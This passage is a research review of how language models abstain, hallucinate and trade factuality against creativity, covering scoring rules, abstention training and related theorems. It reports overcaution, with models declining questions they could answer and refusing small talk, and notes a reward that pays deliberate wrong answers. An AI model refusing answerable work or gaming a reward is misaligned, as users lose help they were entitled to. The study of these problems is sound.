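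According to OpenAI's summary of the work, o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

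p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The terms in pt cancel, leaving p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. If a model is 80% sure of an answer, giving it has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at t = 0.5 and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 at t = 0.9, so the model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. In the table above, the best policy is to decline the 50 least certain questions when the penalty is 1, and to answer only the 20 most certain when it is 9.

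Many earlier hallucination tests also penalised errors. The proposal differs by stating the penalty in the question and by applying it in the main benchmarks instead of another specialised test. If the penalty is hidden, no model can be best for every user, because the right level of caution depends on how much harm an error does. Stating it lets one model adjust its answers to each penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies too much between uses for a benchmark to capture.

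This argument is about what a rational test-taker should do, and a model trained on the same scoring rule may not learn to do it.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Models that decline different numbers of questions are hard to compare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second gives far more correct answers. These figures aren't enough to tell which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

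The standard tool for this is the risk-coverage curve, where risk is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. To draw it, a developer attaches a confidence score to every answer, withholds those below a threshold, and plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves. A lower curve is better. The invented model above has a risk of 58% at full coverage, 26% at half coverage and 5% at 20% coverage. A model trained to abstain normally gives only one point on this graph, so Zhang and colleagues compare its risk with that of the alternative at the same coverage.

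At equal coverage, a lower risk can come only from better answers or from a better choice of what to decline. To separate the two, start with the errors the untuned model makes when it answers everything. Subtract the net number of answers that training corrected (those fixed minus those broken), then subtract the wrong answers that the new policy withholds. Dividing by the number of questions still answered gives

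risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

where r₀ is the untuned model's risk at full coverage and c is the new coverage. A is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the questions answered, and D is the share of declined questions that the untuned model would have got wrong. In the invented example at half coverage, A is 0 and D is 45/50, or 0.9, so the risk is 0.58/0.5 − 0.9 = 0.26. If training also corrected a net four of the remaining answers, A would be 4/50 and the risk would fall to 0.18, with no improvement at all in what the model declines.

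Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions. They tested several methods, including TruthRL, a form of reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. Of the questions the TruthRL model declined, the untuned model would have got 84.3% wrong. When the untuned model's least probable answers were withheld instead, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. Withholding by semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning, did as well as TruthRL (84.6%), and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

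The next table gives each alternative's average risk at the same coverage as the trained method in that row. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct.

| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk (%) | Untuned model, semantic entropy | Untuned model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
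| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

Withholding the untuned model's low-confidence answers beat two of the three methods on average, but not TruthRL. The last column shows the paper's own recipe, which trains the model with a plain right-or-wrong reward and uses the probe to decide when to decline. That reward improves the model's answers but encourages guessing. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for declining, the recipe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. It would be fairer to call this a draw, because all of the lead came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was about 5 points, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

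The stronger argument for withholding answers is that it gives more control, since a hospital and a trivia app can use the same model with different thresholds. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with a higher or lower reward for declining moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, and not always in the expected direction. But withholding also has drawbacks. Semantic entropy needs several samples per question, and a probe needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

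### Over-abstention

R-Tuning is a supervised method that finds questions a model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. It is prone to over-abstention, which means the model declines questions it could have answered correctly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version that sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the question "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong. They compared this version with their own method on four sets of questions, with no documents to consult.

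| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong / declined (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / wrong / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

Qwen lost more than half of its correct answers under R-Tuning, even though the method was meant to teach it to decline only questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL removed nearly as many of Qwen's errors and kept most of its correct answers. In Llama, TruthRL removed more errors than R-Tuning and kept more correct answers. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and the most wrong ones, and the models almost never declined, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

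A fixed reward for declining suits only some levels of difficulty. If a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an expression of uncertainty 0.5, declining has the higher expected score whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics with rewards of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B, which got 19% of the test problems right before training, expressed uncertainty on nearly all of them after training when the reward for doing so was 0.5 or more. Qwen3-8B, which got 75% right before training, hardly ever expressed uncertainty.

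Their remedy, UCPO, compares definite answers only with one another and adjusts the reward for uncertainty to the model's current mix of right, wrong and uncertain answers. On a score that penalises both errors and excessive caution, Llama reached 22.7 on the mathematics tests, compared with 9.0 under the fixed reward of 0.5 and 19.1 before training. But on general-knowledge tests, both models scored slightly below their untuned versions. Withholding some of the untuned model's answers also beat UCPO in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so UCPO seems to prevent the worst collapse, but abstention training is still not clearly worthwhile. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports better results with fixed rewards, finding that moderate ones cut errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

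Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, identify a more basic problem with training on penalties like those Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and σ is a function that turns it into a probability. For a question that the model would get right with probability q, the push that training gives to v is

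σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [q − λ(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)]

λ is the penalty for an error, v₀ is the gate's starting value, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, which normally stops a model from drifting too far. The factor in front multiplies everything, including the KL term. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000. Once a model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the KL penalty therefore has much effect in getting it to start again.

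A model's decisions about whether to answer different questions share parameters, so training on a set where answering loses points overall can make the model decline every question, including easy ones it would keep answering if each decision were learned separately. Che and colleagues produced this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, while its accuracy when forced to answer stayed between 94% and 97%. When they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

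The experiment made a collapse into refusal easy to produce, because the researchers chose a training mixture on which answering lost points and restricted the model's first word to one of two options, answer or refuse. They did not test refusals in free text, and TruthRL shows that a similar reward can work without a total collapse. Still, this model refused questions it could answer, so a low coverage figure alone doesn't show whether a model is unable to answer or is declining to.

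The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every training question and report its confidence, then apply the threshold only in use. With c as the reported confidence and Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but on its own it can also reward deliberate errors. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 points on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% scores 1. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the honest attempt averages 1.39 points and the deliberate error still scores 1. In the small model, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. Like Zhang and colleagues' recipe, it leaves the decision to decline out of training.

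Declining too often in training can also make a model's answers less accurate, because the model gets less practice at solving hard cases. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a system that searches for documents and may decline if they are insufficient. The system could earn reward more easily by declining when the evidence was poor than by finding the answer in good evidence. The researchers therefore added irrelevant documents to some sets of evidence that contained the answer, to give the model practice at answering in difficult cases. Without these examples, average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 2.6 points lower, even though the model could not decline during the test.

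Caution can also affect conversation. *Abstention is not Refusal* (2026) reports that pushing models' internal activations towards declining made them withhold replies to 64–90% of small-talk prompts, up from 8–14%. One model responded to "what's up?" by saying that it had no previous conversation to go on.

### The reverse effect of training for reasoning

Reinforcement learning is also the usual way to make models better at mathematics, where it tends to stop them from declining questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition problems with a reward for correct answers, then tested them on problems that have no answer because essential information is missing. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. One problem gives the average of a list of consecutive integers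 after someone erases one number, but not where the list starts. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusal rates on unanswerable problems fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. The cause is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, since a model is never rewarded for saying "I don't know" if every training problem has an answer.

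Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and on those rewarded the model only for saying "I don't know". The table compares the two kinds of training on the same unanswerable word problems and on GSM8K, a set of solvable school-level problems.

| Model | Refusal of unanswerable problems, ordinary → mixed (%) | Accuracy on GSM8K, ordinary → mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
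| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 80 → 80 |

Three of the models changed sharply, but the smallest barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate recovered and rose far above its original 30%. Accuracy usually fell by a few points, though the drop reached 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. When unanswerable problems made up half of the training data, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

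The training may also make models too cautious. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the study could not show how many answerable factual questions it would also refuse. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems in the training data and found that about 13% failed to meet the standard.

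Other work has found the same effect with different models and tests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets, with questions such as what dose of a drug to give a dog when its weight isn't given. It counted a reply as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing information. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without that training, and letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further. They sometimes noted uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar mismatch between what models recognised while reasoning and how they finally answered.

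*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persisted in newer models. Reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did, and the gap between answering well and abstaining well was wider than in their counterparts without reasoning training. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. The researchers therefore penalized reasoning past that point. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer solvable questions. However, about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with those kinds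 of question.

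## Effects on creativity, variety and fluency

Factuality tuning can change how a model writes as well as what it claims. Tuning made the biographies in Tian and colleagues' study plainer in style, which did little harm, but a similar change would matter more to a novelist who wants an unexpected plot or a chemist who wants twenty different hypotheses to test. Both want things that no existing document supports, so a model that has learned to avoid unsupported statements might serve them badly.

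### Measuring fluency, variety and creativity

Text is fluent if it reads as natural, grammatical language. The usual automatic measure is perplexity, which depends on the probability that a language model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word):

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Researchers either have a second model score the first one's writing, or check how well a modified model still predicts human text. Low perplexity does not guarantee good writing, since a sentence repeated fifty times is very easy to predict.

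Lexical variety is the range of words and phrases in a text. One common score, DIST-N, divides the number of different word sequences by the total number. It does this separately for sequences of two, three and four words, then multiplies the three results. "The dog saw the dog run" contains five two-word sequences, four of them different, and no repeated longer ones, so it scores 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. Scoring each story separately won't show whether a model tells the same story every time.

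Researchers studying creativity often use the psychologist J. P. Guilford's distinction between convergent thinking, which finds a correct solution within the limits of the task, and divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas. Two benchmarks quantify this distinction.

NeoCoder sets programming problems and bans more and more of the usual techniques. Its convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test and use no banned technique. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in a program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. A program with five techniques, one of them new, scores 0.2. This score does not require the program to work, so a broken program can score well if its techniques are unusual.

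In CS4, a model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints. The convergent score is the story's coherence, as rated by a judge model, times the share of constraints the story meets. A story with a coherence of 4 out of 5 that meets half its constraints scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The divergent score is DIST-N, so "divergent creativity" on this benchmark means little more than varied phrasing.

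### Randomness and accuracy

The first evidence of a trade-off between factuality and variety came from comparing two ways of choosing a model's next token. Nucleus sampling, a standard method, picks at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that greedy decoding made fewer factual errors than nucleus sampling but produced repetitive text.

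They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. A sentence can begin in many ways, but after "The treaty was signed in" only a few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p as the sentence goes on and resets it when the next one starts. For the token in position t,

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first token comes from the top 90% of the probability, the fifth from the top 59%, and the twelfth and all later tokens from the top 30%. The results fell between those of ordinary nucleus sampling and greedy decoding. They had fewer errors than nucleus sampling and less repetition than greedy decoding, but lost some variety.

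Those models had no chat training, and the pattern is less clear in newer ones. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at four temperatures. Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. Some questions were about people or things not mentioned in the supplied documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

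Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but higher temperatures reduced fabrication in most models. Exceptions included DeepSeek V3.1, whose fabrication rate on long documents rose from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at temperature 1. Models were also more likely to get stuck in endless loops at temperature 0, in the worst case 48 times as often as at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature can therefore make output less fluent without reducing fabrication. The choice of model affected accuracy much more than temperature did. In six models for which Roig gives the figures, temperature changed overall accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, while the best and worst of the 35 models were 72 points apart.

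### Three run-time methods with different effects

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected that methods for reducing hallucination would also reduce creativity. They applied three such methods to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and scored the output on NeoCoder and CS4.

One method, retrieval, gave the model three passages from a collection of coding tutorials, documentation and programs with each programming problem. In another, Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and then writes a final version.

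DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes the choice of each token. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one makes the prediction, but a program can read a prediction from an earlier layer as well. DoLa favours tokens that become more likely between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. At each step it picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's, and gives each token the score

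log(probability at the last layer) − log(probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose the next word should name the capital of Turkey. The probabilities here are invented.

| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | DoLa score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Ankara | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| Bursa | 0.0001 | 0.01 | excluded |

Greedy decoding would wrongly choose Istanbul, while DoLa chooses Ankara. Bursa would have had the highest score, 4.61, but DoLa excludes any token whose probability at the last layer is less than a tenth of the highest.

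The next table shows how much each method changed divergent creativity relative to the same model without that method. Banerjee and colleagues did not use retrieval for stories, because there is no obvious collection of documents to search.

| Method | Programming (NeoCoder) | Stories (CS4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% in Llama 1B; +2 to +4% in Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; −3 to +2% in Mistral 7B | +5 to +8% in Llama 1B and 8B; about +2% in Mistral 7B |
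| DoLa | −2.5 to −1% in Llama 1B; −2.5 to +3% in Mistral 7B; −1 to −0.5% in the other three | About −8% in Llama 1B; −3 to −2% in Llama 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Retrieval | Between −5 and +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

Convergent creativity barely changed under any of the three methods. The expected loss therefore appeared only with DoLa, and it was small except in the smallest model's stories.

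The results for the other two methods are hard to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification helps because questions make a model reconsider its first idea, but they did not compare it with asking for a second draft, which might help as much. Retrieval had little chance to help or harm. The programming problems were presented within short stories and the collection was mostly technical material, so the retrieved passages probably had little to do with the problems.

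To explain the loss under DoLa, the team trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether a program would be divergently creative. Probes on the early layers, whose predictions DoLa subtracts, did this best. The team then modified DoLa to boost the five layers most associated with creativity and suppress the five least associated. Divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder, and convergent creativity did not fall.

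DoLa's cut-off may also have contributed to the drop in creativity. Ordinary sampling in these tests could choose any token, while DoLa discarded every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, and that alone would make phrasing less varied. The modified method used the same cut-off and still raised creativity, so the cut-off doesn't prevent variety. However, a test of the cut-off by itself would have shown how much it reduces variety.

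More importantly, Banerjee and colleagues did not report hallucination scores for these runs, so their results don't show how much accuracy improved when variety fell by 8%, or whether Chain of Verification improved both accuracy and creativity in these models.

### Shared components for creativity and error

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, make the stronger claim that the trade-off is structural, meaning that it comes from how models represent and generate text rather than from how people prompt or test them. Their evidence comes from changing the internals of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

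They first looked for the components that matter most for creative writing. A component is either an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or a quarter of a processing block that follows the heads. They applied mean ablation to one component at a time, replacing its output with its average over many texts. This keeps the component's typical contribution but removes whatever is specific to the current text.

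After each ablation, the model wrote stories for two tasks. In CS4, GPT-4 judged the stories' creativity. The other task asks for a story of up to five sentences containing three given words, and its surprise score measures how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. Glazer and colleagues ranked the components by how much creativity fell without them and kept the top ten in each model.

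They then ablated these components one at a time while the model answered 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 questions from Natural Questions that people had typed into a search engine. Several of the ablations raised accuracy on both sets more than nearly all of 200 ablations of randomly chosen components did. With one head ablated, for example, Llama correctly named the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo. Answers stayed about the same length. Fluency also changed little, as average perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose only from 6.50 to 6.51 in Qwen and from 6.40 to 6.41 in Llama.

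The second experiment used steering. For each of 50 sets of three words, the researchers prompted the model for one unconventional story and one straightforward story. They averaged the difference in activations between the two to get a "creativity direction". They then added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered TriviaQA questions and wrote stories. Negative strengths in the table steer the model away from creativity.

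| Steering strength | Llama: accuracy (%) | Llama: surprise | Qwen: accuracy (%) | Qwen: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2 | 0.039 | 50.0 | 0.058 |
| −1.5 | 50.2 | 0.036 | 48.0 | 0.062 |
| 0 | 50.2 | 0.051 | 45.0 | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2 | 0.053 | 37.5 | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0 | 0.057 | 33.8 | 0.083 |

At the extreme settings, accuracy and surprise moved in opposite directions in both models. At −2, Llama gained 4 points of accuracy and lost about a quarter of its surprise score. Intermediate settings did not always show this trade-off. At −1.5, Llama's surprise score fell even further with no gain in accuracy, and at +1, Qwen lost 7.5 points of accuracy and became no more surprising.

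Glazer and colleagues also computed a "hallucination direction", the average difference in activations between wrong and right answers to 500 trivia questions. They compared it with the creativity direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

Steering also affected scores on two standard tests of divergent thinking, one on naming unusual uses for common objects and the other on naming unrelated words. Steering away from creativity lowered scores for both models on both tests. Steering towards factuality also lowered all four scores, although two of the drops were tiny. The largest of these drops was in Qwen's score on the unrelated-words test, from 68.1 to 60.7.

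### How far the structural claim holds

The ablations are good evidence that some components help with stories and hurt on trivia. Earlier work had shown only a correlation between creative and inaccurate output, which could have come from a third cause. But Glazer and colleagues plot only the components among the top ten whose gains exceeded those of random components, so their result applies to some creative components, not to creativity as a whole.

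The scoring may also overstate how much the model's knowledge changed. One of the corrected answers listed in the paper is the date a film came out in Canada. The unmodified model began to describe the film instead of giving a date, but after the ablation it gave the date. The model may have known the date before the ablation and become better at answering in the required form.

The creativity direction is similarly ambiguous. The creative prompt included an instruction to avoid the obvious storyline, so a story about petrol, diesel and a pump should not involve filling a car. The direction may therefore partly represent "avoid the obvious", and the obvious answer to a trivia question is usually right. This would explain the loss of accuracy without a deep link between imagination and error.

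The similarity of 0.74 is also less striking than it looks, because directions computed in this way seem to overlap even when their subjects are unrelated. As a control, the researchers compared both directions with one for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews, which should be unrelated to either. The similarities were close to zero in Llama (−0.07 and −0.13), but in Qwen they were −0.46 and −0.39, which is far from zero for vectors with thousands of dimensions.

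Glazer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models of similar size, short-answer questions and mainly creative writing. The models are also much older than the current generation. A short-answer test counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, and it can't show whether the same components cause errors in a long biography.

A shared component creates a trade-off only for methods that change it, which is a bigger problem for the structural claim. Banerjee and colleagues' results fit this reading. DoLa, like ablation and steering, interferes with the model's internal predictions, and it reduced variety. Chain of Verification and retrieval change the text the model reads, and they did not consistently reduce variety. A developer could also apply an internal intervention only to factual questions, much as FLAME did not use its factuality pairs for story requests. Glazer and colleagues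 themselves suggest separating creative and factual modes.

Neither study trained a model to be more factual, so neither measures how preference tuning or reinforcement learning affects creativity. Chaduvula and colleagues guess that one model became slightly less helpful after F-DPO because training on factuality labels may occasionally suppress answers that are stylistically strong but factually uncertain. They did not measure variety.

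### Creative tasks that depend on facts

CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), tests the kind of creativity that has to fit what people already know, as a scientific hypothesis must but a plot twist need not. Each of its 931 questions asks for as many connections as possible between two things, such as the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One answer goes through Max Verstappen, who drove for the same team as Vettel and is Piquet's partner.

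A connection scores from 1 to 5 according to how specific its weakest link is, so that membership of the same small racing team counts for more than citizenship of the same country. If any link is false, the connection scores 0. The total, called creative utility, is

Σ γ^(i−1) × specificity × distance

where i is the connection's place in the list, and distance measures how different it is from those already counted, from 0 for a repeat to 1 for something entirely new. The factor γ stands for the reader's patience, and a value below 1 makes later connections worth less. A program puts the connections in the order that gives the best total.

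Suppose a model offers three connections and γ is 0.9. One is true and has a specificity of 4. Another is true, with a specificity of 3 and a distance of 0.5 from the first. The third is false, with a specificity of 5 and a distance of 1 from both. The fact check excludes the false connection, so the list scores 4 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 5.35. Without the fact check, the false connection would rank first and the list would score 5 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 3 × 0.5, or about 9.8.

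With γ at 0.9, removing false connections cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's creative utility from 19.3 to 13.4 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.7 to 10.4. This filter only removes items from a list, so it can hardly do anything except lower the list's score, though Wadhwa and colleagues describe the drop as models trading factuality for utility.

Comparisons between models are more informative, and they don't show a simple trade-off between accuracy and the number of connections found. GPT-5 found an average of 17.8 true connections per question, and the judge model accepted 86% of its individual links. Gemini 3 Pro found 5.9 and the judge accepted 76%, so the model that found more connections was also more accurate. But caution does seem to reduce the number found. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 4.6 true connections, which Wadhwa and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to withhold answers that might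 be false. They report similar behaviour in Claude Haiku 4.5, which spent more effort on checking and found 2.8. These explanations come from reading the outputs, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

One of the researchers checked 346 links by hand and found that the fact-checking judge had wrongly rejected 23% of the true ones, often because they involved obscure people or things. If such errors were independent, a connection with three true links would pass only 46% of the time (0.77³). Factuality tuning that used a judge like this as a reward would penalise the unusual but true connections that make an answer creative.

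*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Glazer and colleagues. Its benchmark, Whiteboard, scores imagination and hallucination in the same response, and counts an invention as imagination only if the prompt allows it. One prompt states that a character, Priya, remembers left and right by touch and that the marble floor has raised cracks. In the model's story, she uses the cracks as a map to find the exit, which is new but uses only the given facts. In another story, a character identifies a market stall from the weight of some coins, which nothing in the prompt supports.

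Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an antidote to hallucination. They gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models and looked for correlations between seven kinds of imagination and nine kinds of hallucination, each scored in three ways. Of the 189 correlations, 23 passed their statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative. For instance, models that wrote more imaginative stories tended to add fewer unsupported details.

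That conclusion goes too far. Some of the negative correlations follow almost directly from the definitions. The strongest, −0.81, is between skill at drawing analogies and the error of carrying over features that don't belong, and avoiding that error is a large part of drawing a good analogy. The overall correlation was −0.41 by the automatic scores but only −0.14 when people rated the same responses. It also shrank to −0.09 after the researchers controlled for general capability, although their measure of capability was based on imagination scores.

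A correlation across models does not show what will happen when a developer changes one of them. A more capable model may be better at both imagination and accuracy, while steering any single model toward one still weakens the other, so the results of Tang and colleagues and of Glazer and colleagues can both be right.

### Theorems on validity and breadth

Several mathematical results address the related question of whether a model can produce only valid statements and still cover the full range of them. Computer scientists call this coverage "breadth".

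Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that has had only its initial training, on text without errors. They call a model calibrated if all the statements it generates with about the same probability have a combined probability that matches how often such statements occur in the source of the training text. This definition does not concern the confidence expressed in the model's answers.

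Suppose the text contains 1,000 reports of what people had for lunch, and 200 of them appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next true report is not already in the text at about 200/1,000, or 20%. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen reports about 20% of its probability. If there are 10,000 plausible unseen reports and only 100 are true, the model cannot distinguish them, so about 99% of that probability goes to false ones and nearly 20% of its reports will be hallucinations. The birthday result by Kalai and colleagues builds on this one.

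A model that only repeated reports from its training text would make no errors, but it would be uncalibrated and would never produce a new report. Kalai and Vempala concluded that models may need further training to stop inventing arbitrary facts. They found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training text, or about subjects that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

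*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game without probabilities. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list, where a language is an infinite set of valid strings. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string it has not yet seen. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid.

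Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a successful strategy exists for any list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because in many such games the learner can never work out which language the opponent picked. But the strategy may keep its output valid by using less and less of the language.

For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers and every language on the list contains all the even numbers. Language 1 adds the odd number 1, Language 3 adds 1 and 3, Language 5 adds 1, 3 and 5, and so on. A final language, All, contains every whole number. A learner that only produces new even numbers is always right, but it misses nearly all the odd numbers if the opponent picked All.

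Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a learner could also achieve full breadth, meaning that the strings it can produce, together with those it has seen, eventually match the language exactly. They proved that a large class of models, including those that generate text one token at a time, cannot do this for most lists of languages.

In the example, the opponent can defeat any learner. It first reveals strings from Language 1 until the learner settles on exactly that range, as any learner that can succeed on Language 1 eventually must. It then reveals the number 3 and continues with Language 3 until the learner settles on that, then reveals 5, and so on without end. The opponent ends up revealing every whole number, so the language was All, yet the learner's range was repeatedly too narrow. A learner could avoid this by always allowing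 every odd number, but then it would keep making errors if the language was Language 1.

The difficulty disappears if the opponent must also reveal invalid strings and label them as such. The learner can then assume that all odd numbers are valid until the opponent labels one invalid. If the language is Language 5, the opponent will eventually label 7 as invalid, and the learner can settle on the right range. If the language is All, the opponent never labels an odd number invalid, and the learner was right from the start. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that with negative examples a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth for any list of languages that can be numbered.

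Factuality tuning often uses negative examples, such as rejected answers in DPO or responses that earn no reward because a checker found a contradiction, so the impossibility result doesn't mean that tuning must narrow what a model can produce. If anything, the result supports training on wrong answers as well as right ones, since supervised fine-tuning on correct answers alone supplies only positive examples.

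The positive result is just as idealised, because the learner in the game has unlimited time and eventually sees every invalid string, always with the correct label. A real developer may have a few thousand pairs of answers and a judge that sometimes rejects true statements.

The theorems on breadth also treat a string as either possible or impossible, whereas a real language model gives almost every string a nonzero probability. By that standard, an ordinary model already has full breadth and is never perfectly valid. In practice, the distribution of probability matters, as with Binary RAR's drift towards short answers, but these theorems don't quantify it.

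The theorems also don't apply to stories, because a plot can't be factually wrong, so they don't predict that a model that gets fewer birthdays wrong will write duller fiction. For factual writing, the lunch report example suggests that losing some breadth does little harm. If the model stopped producing unseen reports, it would lose 20% of its output, but 99% of the lost reports would have been false.

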